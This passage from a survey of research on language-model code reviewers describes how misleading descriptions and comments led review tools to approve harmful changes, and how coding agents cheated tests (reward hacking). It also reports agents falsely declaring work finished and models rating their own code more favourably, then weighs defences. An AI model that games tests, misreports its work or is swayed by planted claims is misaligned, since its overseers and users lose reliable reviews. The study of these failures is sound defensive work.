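*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eight other models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept the code fixed and varied what the prompt said about its author, the aim of the review or the result of an earlier check. On 435 pairs of vulnerable and safe C and C++ functions, each percentage-point rise in the detection rate came with a 0.994-point rise in the false alarm rate (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073). This suggests that the prompt mainly changed how readily the models flagged any code, whether vulnerable or safe.

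The match is close partly because the models did badly. Half the functions in the set were vulnerable, and precision stayed at around 50%, about what guessing would achieve. If a model can barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, anything that makes it flag more code will raise both detections and false alarms. A more skilled reviewer could lose detections without a large drop in false alarms, so this result doesn't show that framing is harmless.

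The stated aim of the review mattered most. All eight models had detection rates 14 to 36 points higher when the prompt stressed the harm of missing a vulnerability than when it stressed the benefit of letting safe code through. Nearly all of that difference came from the second wording, which lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A team annoyed by false alarms might add such a sentence to its review prompt and wouldn't notice the drop in detection unless it also measured missed vulnerabilities.

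Not every model's verdicts moved in the direction the prompt suggested. GPT-5.2 flagged 9 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Similar detection rates across prompts can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same detection rate whether the prompt attributed the code to a senior or a junior author, but its verdict changed on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other.

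Claims about the author moved verdicts by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as use of memory after it has been released, and by 8.6 points for flaws with an easily recognised pattern. This makes sense if the claims mostly change verdicts when the code alone leaves the reviewer unsure.

It's debatable whether every such shift is a bias. If a reliable scanner had passed the code, a reviewer following Bayes' rule would need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a warning should prompt closer reading, which wouldn't increase false alarms, and that a good reputation doesn't remove a vulnerability. The first point assumes that the reviewer can settle the question by reading more closely, which these models often couldn't do. A stronger reason not to trust the text is that its author may have an interest in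 the verdict, and the reviewer usually has no record of how often that author's assurances have been true.

### When the text is meant to deceive

Four studies tested text written to mislead the reviewer, with very different results. Alexopoulos and colleagues got review tools built on Claude Code and CodeRabbit to approve 32 of 33 harmful changes. Shahriar and colleagues found that misleading text suppressed up to 97% of a model's earlier detections, but all of it combined suppressed only 16% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on about 1,000 misleadingly described changes. The weaker agents' rejection rates were about 20 percentage points lower than the leading ones', and one agent rejected only 10% of the changes in one group. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading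 comments changed the detection rates of eight models by at most five percentage points, with no significant effect on any of them.

The test material probably explains much of the disagreement. Thornton wrote 100 short samples, typically 15 to 60 lines, each with one vulnerability that a static analyser could find. The five commercial models detected 89–96% of these vulnerabilities when the code had no comments. Surrounding text has less influence when the code gives such a clear answer. Thornton also varied only the comments. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, so it couldn't detect a model that flagged everything.

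Using a better model helps. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust agents in Melo and colleagues' study, though GPT-5.5 still approved some of the harmful changes. The study's benchmark excludes changes that two smaller models both rejected, so the rates describe hard cases. It also contains only harmful changes, so the rates don't show how often agents would wrongly reject changes from honest contributors.

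### Withholding the description

The simplest defence is to hide the author's text from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on their 33 harmful changes, giving 17 to Claude Code and 16 to CodeRabbit. The table shows how many each tool still failed to reject.

| Text withheld from the reviewer | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
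| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 | 3 |

Hiding only the pull request description restored rejection in 16 of the 32 cases, and hiding all three kinds of text restored it in 12 more. The remaining four changes had also passed with neutral text. Hiding all three therefore removed the effect of the misleading text on both tools, but didn't improve their reviews beyond that. Hiding only the description would have left most of CodeRabbit's failures in place, because either the commit message or the comments could be enough to change its verdict.

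Every change in this test was harmful, so the experiment couldn't show how many good changes a reviewer would reject if it couldn't see the author's explanation. That number could be considerable. *LAURA* (2025), a method for generating review comments, gives the model the title and description because they explain why the author made a change and help the model locate problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise argues that review quality depends on first finding the right context, including linked issues, past discussions and design documents.

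Lin and colleagues found that developers reject many of CodeRabbit's comments because they chose the criticised design on purpose. A reviewer that can't read a change's description is likely to object to more of these choices, and it can't notice when the change does something other than what its author claims. Melo and colleagues found that agents often rejected harmful changes when the description made claims they could check against the code, so a false description sometimes helps expose the problem.

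Thornton tested how deleting comments before review affects detection. DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0%, which Thornton attributes to the loss of useful context. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek had also scored 89.0% on the original samples without comments, and its improvement with misleading comments wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.219). Detection rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rose after the deletion.

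A compromise is to review the code twice, with and without the comments, and keep every finding from either pass. In Thornton's test, this recovered 35% of the vulnerabilities that the models had missed, compared with 30% for deleting comments. However, it doubles the price and keeps the false alarms from both passes. If each pass wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs, the rate in Farrag's experiment, the two together would reject between 5.9% and 11.8%, depending on how often they rejected the same programs.

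Giving the reviewer a static analyser's output and asking it to confirm each warning worked better still, recovering 47% of the vulnerabilities it had missed. But Thornton had checked beforehand that such tools could find every vulnerability in the set, so the hints were unusually good. If the analyser missed a flaw, its output would help less or even act as another assurance that the code is safe. A filter that warned the model about suspicious comments recovered none of the missed vulnerabilities, because the comments hadn't caused the misses.

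### Keeping claims apart from instructions

Another defence lets the reviewer read the author's text but limits its influence on the review. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for AI review of scientific papers and their code, recommends treating every submitted fragment as hostile, keeping instructions separate from evidence, and using software rules to stop submitted text from overriding the review prompt. A code review system that followed this advice would put the author's description in a marked field and tell the model to examine the contents without following any instructions in them.

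Thornton describes two techniques that support this. Developers can train a model to give its operator's instructions priority over commands in the data (an instruction hierarchy). They can also mark untrusted input so that the model can recognise it (spotlighting). Both work better against hidden commands than against false claims. The claim that the tests pass contains no command, and a model can correctly treat it as data but still accept it as true.

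Warning the model about false claims has had mixed results. Shahriar and colleagues added a system prompt that named the places where misleading text could appear and said that the code's author might have written it. With the warning, the share of earlier detections that the misleading text suppressed fell from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2. It remained between 39% and 88% for the five open models and rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Thornton's experiment, a prompt that called all comments untrusted cut the misses that comments had caused from 14 to 4, while a prompt that imposed a fixed method of analysis cut them only to 10. A team would have to test a warning on the model it uses.

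Melo and colleagues recommend extracting the author's claims first and then verifying them separately. If the author writes in the description that another function already validates the input, the reviewer would list that claim, find the function and check that the input passes through it. A claim about an outside document or an earlier approval would stay unconfirmed until somebody supplied the evidence. This keeps the useful part of the description, since the reviewer can use true claims to decide where to look. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* makes a compatible suggestion, that summaries of the context should state where each piece came from and how certain it is.

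A reviewer may be less swayed by the description if it records a verdict on the code before reading it. Bui's writer agents resisted mistaken criticism much better when they recorded their evidence before reading the criticism. None of these experiments tested that order with reviewers. They also didn't test what happens when the author can reply and repeat the claim, which gives a reviewer more chances to defer.

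A team can measure how much such text affects its own reviewer. *Review the Code, Not the Story* proposes rerunning some reviews with invented details about the author and comparing the results. For code, the team would submit the same change under several descriptions and count the verdicts that differ. It should count verdict changes in both directions, because Sonnet 4.6 changed 27 verdicts but the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. It should also rerun some reviews with identical text, since models sometimes change their verdicts for no visible reason. The test should include both sound and defective code changes.

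### When the tests pass but the code is wrong

A true reassurance can also mislead, because code can pass its tests without solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking when a system has learned to pursue the score instead of the goal. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models as verifier agents, reviewers that accept or reject a finished submission. When the verifiers could send a rejected submission back for another attempt, all of them reduced the share of final submissions that cheated the tests. Several reduced it to zero or nearly zero, regardless of which model had written the code.

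Even verifiers that accepted almost no cheating submissions also rejected some genuine solutions, which Hu and colleagues had identified by hand. In a simpler experiment with a single accept-or-reject decision, most verifiers accepted more of the cheating submissions when the prompt told them that all the tests had passed. This was true, but the submissions had been written to produce that result.

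## Second and later rounds of review

Most of the reviewers described so far read the code once. Each further round is another chance to catch a bug, but the reviewer usually starts it with a record of what both agents have already claimed.

It is also hard to know when to stop reviewing. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines the records of a coding workflow whose instructions called for one review of each artefact, such as a specification or a task file. The records contain 111 review reports on 20 artefacts. Reviews continued after reports with no blocking findings, and one specification went through eight more reviews after a plain approval.

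### Starting from a clean session

In context-separated review, the reviewer receives the finished work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives two reasons for leaving the conversation out. It may anchor the model to its earlier decisions, and it may run to more than 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for the work itself.

Song tested the idea on the 30 artifacts with planted errors (ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) that were later used to compare Claude and GPT reviewers. In this test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed only its own work. A review in a fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% for a second pass in the original session (p = 0.004). But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh review (p = 0.26).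 Song had first reported that the fresh review beat the single review too, but dropped the claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

A second review therefore seems to go better in a new session, though the comparison is confounded. The new-session reviews were in English and the others in Korean. The script for the second pass also included a warning that the model might have missed something and an instruction to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned, which amounts to asking for new complaints.

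### One pass against two

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second round of review helps when every reviewer starts in a fresh session. Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 artifacts either once or twice. In one version of the second round, the reviewer saw only the artifact. In another, it also saw questions that followed from the first review, and in a third, it saw those questions with answers from a separate author session. Song pooled the findings from both rounds, and a program matched them to the errors planted in the artifacts. The counts in the table are averages per artifact.

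| Review | F1 | Precision | Recall | Planted errors found, of 5 | False findings | Repeated findings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One pass | 0.376 | 0.297 | 0.529 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 |
| Two, with questions and answers | 0.303 | 0.204 | 0.607 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 |
| Two, with questions only | 0.293 | 0.197 | 0.591 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 |
| Two, with nothing from the first | 0.263 | 0.168 | 0.620 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 |

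One pass had the best F1 on 25 of the 30 artifacts. It also did best on the ten programs, at 0.354 compared with 0.255 to 0.308 for two passes. In a pilot on ten artifacts, a third round lowered F1 again, from 0.270 to 0.216.

With questions and answers, the second round added 0.37 real errors per artifact and 3.24 false ones, or about nine false findings for each real one. Song concludes that the best number of rounds is one, but that depends on how much harm a missed bug would do, which F1 doesn't measure. As a rough estimate using OpenAI's rule for when a comment is worth posting, if checking a finding takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty, a finding with a 10% chance of being right is worth reading only if catching the bug would save at least four and a half hours or so. Catching some security bugs would easily save that much time, but catching a confusing error message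 wouldn't.

The ranking of the two-round versions is less secure than the single pass's lead. Song counted a second description of the same planted error against precision, and a reviewer that has not seen the first round naturally repeats much of it. A program could merge many of these repeats. With the repeats excluded, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.41 for one pass, 0.37 for two rounds with questions and answers, and 0.35 for each of the other two versions. One pass still leads, but the version with a fully independent second round is no longer clearly the worst.

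The experiment has other weaknesses. It used one model, and it ran the fully independent version once and the others three times. The matching program relied on nearby line numbers and shared keywords, so it would count a real bug that nobody had planted as false, though Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found no such bugs. The single fresh review also scored much higher than in the earlier study, 0.376 compared with 0.286. Song attributes the increase to a better matching program, but that wouldn't change the number of findings per review, which rose from an average of 4.5 to 9.3. The comparisons within the experiment are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

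### Pressure and drift

Song attributes the extra false findings mainly to pressure to report. The first round catches the errors that are easy to find, and a reviewer asked for more starts to speculate. On one program, the reviewer found three planted errors in the first round and made seven new findings in the second. Only one of the seven was real, and the rest included style suggestions, speculative worries about performance and hypothetical edge cases. The prompt contributed by telling the second-round reviewer to focus on finding new errors.

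Pressure can't explain the result of the fully independent version, however. That reviewer didn't know about the first round, so it had no reason to think the easy errors were gone. It added 4.47 false findings per artifact, slightly fewer than the 5.23 in a first review, and mostly found the same planted errors again. Reviewers that knew about the first round added even fewer false findings. Much of the fall in F1 comes from joining two noisy lists, and any effect of pressure is additional.

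The second explanation is drift, in which the reviewer starts reviewing the conversation instead of the code. The pilot prompt asked the reviewer to check the author's answers as well. In one case, three of its four new findings criticised those answers, for example because a suggested fix mixed up data types. Such criticism can be correct without identifying a defect in the artifact. When Song told the reviewer to use the answers only for reference, false findings fell slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

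Drift probably did little harm in the main experiment, where reviewers that saw the answers made slightly fewer false findings than reviewers that saw only the questions. It could matter more in a long thread full of rejected fixes. Song suggests giving the reviewer a structured summary of earlier findings instead of the raw conversation. Another option is a later round that only audits existing findings.

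### Pooling and voting

Song advises teams with spare computing power to run several independent reviews in parallel. The two fully independent reviews had the lowest score because Song kept everything that either reviewer reported. For the parallel reviews, Song kept a finding only if at least two of three reviewers made it, which gave an F1 of 0.393. That is better than any two-round version but only 0.017 above a single review, and it takes three times as many reviews. Song reports no significance test for the gain over a single review.

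If each review independently reports a given real error with probability *r*, pooling two reviews catches it with probability 1 − (1 − r)², and a two-of-three vote keeps it with probability 3r² − 2r³. At the 53% recall of a single review, pooling would catch 78% of real errors and voting 54%. If a given false finding has a 20% chance of appearing in each review (an invented figure), pooling keeps it 36% of the time and voting about 10%. Voting helps because false findings vary more from one review to the next than real ones do.

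Reviews by the same model are far from independent, though. Pooling two raised recall only to 62%, not the 78% expected from independent reviews, because the second reviewer missed most of the errors that the first had missed. False complaints can also recur. When Farrag asked for a second review of 167 rejected programs that the audit had labelled correct, only 28 were accepted. Some of the repeated rejections were right, since many of these programs turned out to have defects. Still, a vote removes only the mistakes that a model makes inconsistently, and leaves any misreading that it makes every time.

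In Song's later comparison, Opus paired with GPT-5.4 caught more of the 150 planted errors than Opus paired with itself. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only two more. These gains come from pooling the reviewers' findings, so the false findings add up too. Any product that combines several reviewers, like GitHub's new Copilot tier, has to choose between pooling their findings and requiring some form of agreement.

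### When the code changes between rounds

Nobody revised the artifacts between Song's two rounds, so the second reviewer searched the same text as the first. In a pull request, the second round usually covers edited code, which may contain new bugs. Song's result is a reason not to review unchanged code repeatedly, but it doesn't justify leaving a revision unreviewed.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, six re-reviews reported blocking findings in a revised artefact after an earlier report had none. The records can't show whether the earlier review missed these problems or the revision introduced them, or even how many were real. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes nine rounds of auditing the written instructions for a group of agents, which found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The rises in the third and fifth rounds came when the audit's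 scope widened.

Something similar happened with the draft of Song's own paper on context separation. One fresh reviewer found 15 errors, mostly in numbers and structure. A later one, asked to focus on the references, found 3 missing references and wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. These cases are anecdotal, but they suggest that a later round is more useful when it examines something the earlier rounds didn't.

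*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, the largest test on code that changes during review. It was built from 2,269 merged pull requests in five programming languages, each with two to ten rounds of human review (3.8 on average). The model receives the current diff and the discussion so far, and must list the defects and mark each one as new, open, resolved or reopened. The answer key lists the defects that human reviewers raised. A language model extracted them from the discussions, and experienced developers checked the results.

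The seven models are now about a year old or older. The table gives their F1 scores by round:

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
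| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing history that a model has to keep track of. Language models can do worse as their context fills up. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 fit this explanation well, but those for GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2 don't, since both models scored about as well in round 9 as in round 2.

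A simpler explanation could also account for part of the decline: the pull requests that lasted nine rounds, the only ones that count toward the round 9 score, were probably harder to review from the start. Few reached round 10, where four of the seven models have identical scores. A fairer test would give a model the same late-round diff with and without the earlier discussion.

### Resolved, forgotten or taken on trust

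Even when a model identified a real defect, it often got the defect's status wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the status correctly for 79.7% of the defects it found, GPT-5.2 for 71.2% and Qwen3 Max for 44.3%. The most common mistake, at 38.3% of the total, was to call a resolved defect new, so that the writer agent is asked to fix something it has already fixed.

Four programmers also read the false findings and the missed defects and assigned each a cause:

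| Error | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| False finding | Raised a resolved defect again | 32.5% |
| False finding | Reported an optional or speculative suggestion as a defect | 27.8% |
| False finding | Didn't know the project's conventions | 22.4% |
| False finding | Ignored the language or software version in use | 12.1% |
| False finding | Other | 5.2% |
| Missed defect | Dropped an unresolved defect from an earlier round | 25.1% |
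| Missed defect | Overlooked effects elsewhere in the code | 23.4% |
| Missed defect | Didn't grasp what the code was meant to do | 22.3% |
| Missed defect | Took a partial fix for a complete one | 15.2% |
| Missed defect | Believed the developer without checking the code | 6.5% |
| Missed defect | Other | 7.5% |

The largest cause in each group is a failure to keep track of earlier rounds. Confirmation bias accounts for fewer cases. It clearly explains the 6.5% of misses in which the model took the developer's word, and perhaps some of the 15.2% in which it accepted a partial fix. The speculative suggestions resemble the ones that Song attributes to pressure, but a reviewer can make those in a first round too. All of these causes are the programmers' interpretations, because the output doesn't show why a model failed to mention a defect.

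Existing review tools didn't solve the tracking problem. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it directly and 0.31 inside PR-Agent, an open-source review tool designed for a single pass.

### Twenty requests in a row

A mistake that survives review can also stay in the code after the pull request is merged. Cuadron and Gupta tested this in the same study that found reviewers performed close to chance on repository changes. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code it had left after the earlier requests. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agent never saw the results.

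On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but their final code passed all of a chain's tests for only 51% of the chains. Only 39% of the chains had no failed request or newly broken test along the way. Small error rates can produce a figure this low, since an agent that fails 5% of requests at random gets through 20 without a failure 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The failures also made later ones more likely. An agent would declare a request done when its own tests passed, even if they had missed a bug, and the next request then built on the broken code. Requests that started from such code failed about twice as often as requests that started from clean code. They also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests on the original developers' code, so the difficulty of the requests doesn't fully explain the gap. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell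 from 93.9% with no earlier failures to 69.1% with three or more. Agents eventually fixed only 14–33% of the test failures.

When their own code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on it almost as well as on human code, with an average difference of one point. The damage therefore came from unnoticed mistakes, not from an agent having written the code.

A reviewer agent would have done little to prevent this, since the ten models judged finished changes correctly only 53% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting the wrong version and accepting the correct one in 18.8% of the matched pairs, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 3.7%. The reviewers ran their own tests in nearly every review, but those tests distinguished the two versions in at most 12.8% of pairs.

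Further rounds did help when the feedback came from the hidden tests. Telling agents only that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In a separate trial with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating that message for up to eight rounds raised the share of repaired mistakes from 30% to between 54% and 59%. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the message without test names.

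The agents also tolerated some false alarms. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed projects fell by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit.

### Separating confirmation bias from its lookalikes

None of these multi-round experiments isolates confirmation bias. Isolating it requires keeping the work the same and changing only what the reviewer believes about it, as in the single-turn framing experiments. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) does this across turns with ten leading models, on tasks that include judging whether code is correct and whether to approve a pull request. The models often rated the same action or piece of code more favourably when it appeared as their own work, in an earlier turn or in the same one. The effect was strongest when a model judged something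 it had just produced, and much weaker or absent when the work came from another model or a person.

Earlier verdicts can influence later reviewers in a similar way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests model judges that see earlier scores presented as previous judgments, and concludes that the scores compromise the judges' independence. It also notes that earlier scores sometimes help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. A previous verdict is evidence, so a second-round reviewer is biased only if it gives that verdict more weight than the first reviewer's track record justifies.

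Song's two-round experiment shows little sign of such a pull. Reviewers that saw the earlier questions and answers found 0.37 new planted errors per artifact, and those that saw nothing found 0.43. The difference is small, given that the second figure comes from one run. The agents in the long request chains had no reliable way to tell that code was broken, and they kept building on it. Neither loyalty to a past verdict nor a crowded context can explain this, because those agents remembered no earlier conversation.

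Models can be lenient towards their own code for at least two reasons. One is the influence of the conversation in which they wrote it. That can't explain why the GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's review test were lenient towards their own wrong changes, because they reviewed them in fresh sessions. The models more likely misread the requirement in the same way when writing and reviewing the code. A fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but correcting a repeated misreading takes a different reviewer or a test that doesn't depend on the model's understanding.

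## Adversarial Review: a critic that must cite code

A false finding does less harm if someone catches it before the writer agent acts on it. At OpenAI, contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's false comments. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) use a critic agent to check the review instead. Their protocol, AR, runs the writer, reviewer and critic as separate calls to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

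### An argument over frozen code

The writer agent first produces code or a plan for it. Nobody may edit this version while the reviewer and critic discuss it. The reviewer writes a review that ends in approval or a request for changes. A fresh critic, given the same material, then checks whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any, and ends with "agree" or "disagree". If it disagrees, the reviewer revises the review, and a critic examines the new one. This inner loop continues until the two agree or reach five rounds.

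In the outer loop, AR accepts a version of the code only if the reviewer found no flaws on its first pass and the critic agreed immediately. Otherwise the writer agent edits the code, and a new inner loop starts on the new version.

Freezing the code stops the writer from "repairing" a bug that the critic is about to show doesn't exist, but the stopping rule partly undoes this protection. Suppose the reviewer reports that `parseExpiry` returns 0 on malformed input, the critic points to the line that raises an error, and the reviewer withdraws the finding. Both agents now approve the code, but because the rule requires them to approve it immediately, the writer still has to produce another version with nothing to fix. In the *Fixed or Deleted?* tests, agents in that position usually edited the code anyway.

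### Six methods on contest problems

Qiu and Gill built up to AR in steps, testing each on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 57 of them rated hard.

| Method | How it reviews | Agents | Problems passed | Hard problems passed, of 57 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | The writer criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Single reviewer | One review, one edit | 2 | 77% | 36 |
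| Two reviewers | Two independent reviews, one edit | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | Three independent reviews and a meta-reviewer, up to two rounds | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| AR | A reviewer and a critic who argue | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The paper's text gives MARS 85% and 43 hard problems, but the gains in the same sentence (five percentage points and three problems) match the table.

In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a review method designed to use fewer tokens than debate. In a debate, every agent reads every other agent's messages, so token use climbs steeply as the group grows. In MARS, each reviewer sees the task and the author agent's answer, but not the other reviews, and returns a decision, a confidence score and its reasons. A meta-reviewer reads all the reviews and decides whether to accept the answer. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author a single set of suggestions. On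 GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% with MARS, using 7,903 tokens per question, and 47.5% with debate, using 17,083.

Wang and colleagues tested MARS on exam questions and school maths, not code. They warn that a mistaken rejection by the meta-reviewer can lead the author agent to abandon a correct answer. When they gave the reviewers contrasting personas, some aggressive, scores on GPQA and GSM8K fell for all five models. The researchers suspect that the aggressive reviewers found fault with correct answers and confused the meta-reviewer.

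Qiu and Gill conclude that two reviewing agents that interact can do better than four that don't. But the numbers are small. AR's 87% is 91 problems, compared with 86 for MARS and 81 with no review. Even if AR solved every problem that MARS solved and five more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. The setups also differ in how much editing they allow. The single-reviewer and two-reviewer setups each led to one edit and MARS allowed two rounds, but AR kept sending the code back until both agents approved it immediately. Some of AR's lead may therefore come from the extra edits rather than the critic. The experiment doesn't include a single reviewer allowed to continue until it approved, which would have separated the two explanations.

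### Last place on pull requests

LiveCodeBench scores the final program, not the review. To score reviews directly, Qiu and Gill used *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark that compares an agent's comments with those human reviewers left on merged pull requests. They ran the inner loop alone on 100 pull requests, and GPT-5.2 judged which comments matched.

Plain AR had the lowest F1, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for the single reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for the two reviewers.

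In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three hedged concerns. The critic confirmed the concerns and, when asked what was missing, added a speculative bug of its own, much as agents do in repeated rounds of review. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. AR's F1 on that pull request was 0.250.

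In the second case, the reviewer approved a defective change. The critic raised a real concern, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code, but the critic backed down and the final review left out the bug. AR scored 0.286. MARS, whose reviewers can't persuade one another to drop a concern, caught the bug and scored 0.667.

Qiu and Gill call both cases false consensus, because the protocol ends as soon as the agents agree. Someone who sees only the outcome may also mistake the agreement for independent confirmation by two agents.

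### Three permitted replies

Their repair changes only the prompts. The critic must end with one of three replies, and each requires a particular response from the reviewer.

| Critic's reply | When the critic may use it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every finding is real and there is nothing to add | Keep every finding unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts a finding | Revise the finding in light of that code, or drop it |
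| Disagree, with a concern | The critic doubts a finding but has no code that contradicts it | Cite code in the diff that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

Under these rules, a critic can refute the false finding by citing the line in `parseExpiry` that raises an error, but not by merely saying that malformed input is unlikely. If the critic only expresses doubt, the reviewer must recheck the code and must not fall back to approving just because the critic called a finding speculative. With these prompts, AR's F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the five results.

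The critic has to cite code only to reject a finding, not to add one. Under its new prompt, the reviewer must incorporate any missed bug that the critic names, whichever reply the critic gives. This would have kept the real bug in the second case, because the reviewer could not have dismissed it, but it would also have let in the critic's speculative bug in the first. Findings that both agents accept don't need a citation either, so a hedged concern can still become a comment if the critic confirms it. The rules also don't cover findings that the diff neither confirms nor refutes. This gap matters because many complaints about pull requests depend on code in other files.

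### Scored on the pull requests that suggested it

Qiu and Gill found the two failures on these 100 pull requests, rewrote the prompts to address them, and scored the new prompts on the same 100. They don't mention a held-out set. They made only one revision, which limits how closely the prompts could fit the data, but some of the improvement may not carry over to other pull requests. The lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.030, and they give no confidence interval. They also don't report precision and recall separately, so the improvement could come from fewer false findings or from more findings of every kind.

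The choice of pull requests may also favour the repair. Kumar kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments, so a reviewer that approves always misses something. The repair discourages approval and makes the reviewer adopt the critic's additions, both of which should help on this benchmark. If most pull requests were sound, the repair could cause more false alarms, which this benchmark can't measure.

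The F1 of 0.533 also measures how closely the agent's comments match those of human reviewers, not whether they are correct. As in SWR-Bench, reporting a real bug that the human reviewers missed lowers the agent's score, a limitation Qiu and Gill acknowledge. The judging is reasonably good but not exact. Kumar's judge had an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a check with a second judge gave 0.616.

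The absolute scores don't fit well with Kumar's either. Given only the diff, the eight models that Kumar tested found 15–31% of the issues that people had raised. Qiu and Gill's single reviewer nearly reached an F1 of 0.5, which requires a recall of at least a third even with no false findings. The two experiments must differ in the model, the sample or the scoring, so it is only safe to compare scores within each experiment.

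### Real repositories

To test AR on whole projects, Qiu and Gill used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python repositories. The agent edits the repository, and hidden tests check the result. This time they wrote AR as a page of instructions for Claude Code, which decided when to call the reviewer and critic. They used the plain version with two replies, not the repaired one.

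AR resolved 75.2% of the issues, MARS 72.6%, and Claude Code without review 71.6%. AR solved 13 more issues than MARS and 18 more than Claude Code alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as Claude Code alone, so each of those 18 additional issues took roughly as many extra tokens as 97 unreviewed attempts.

Whether these leads are statistically significant depends on how often one method fixed an issue and the other didn't, which Qiu and Gill don't report. The lead over MARS would be significant only if this happened on fewer than about 40 of the 500 issues, and the lead over Claude Code alone only if it happened on fewer than about 75. The benchmark is also noisy. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct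 fixes. That is more than four times AR's lead of 18 over Claude Code alone.

AR also had an advantage unrelated to its critic. Its agent wrote a plan covering the root cause, proposed fix, alternatives and risks, and the reviewer and critic examined it before the agent edited anything. MARS reviewed only the finished patch. Writing a plan might have helped even without review.

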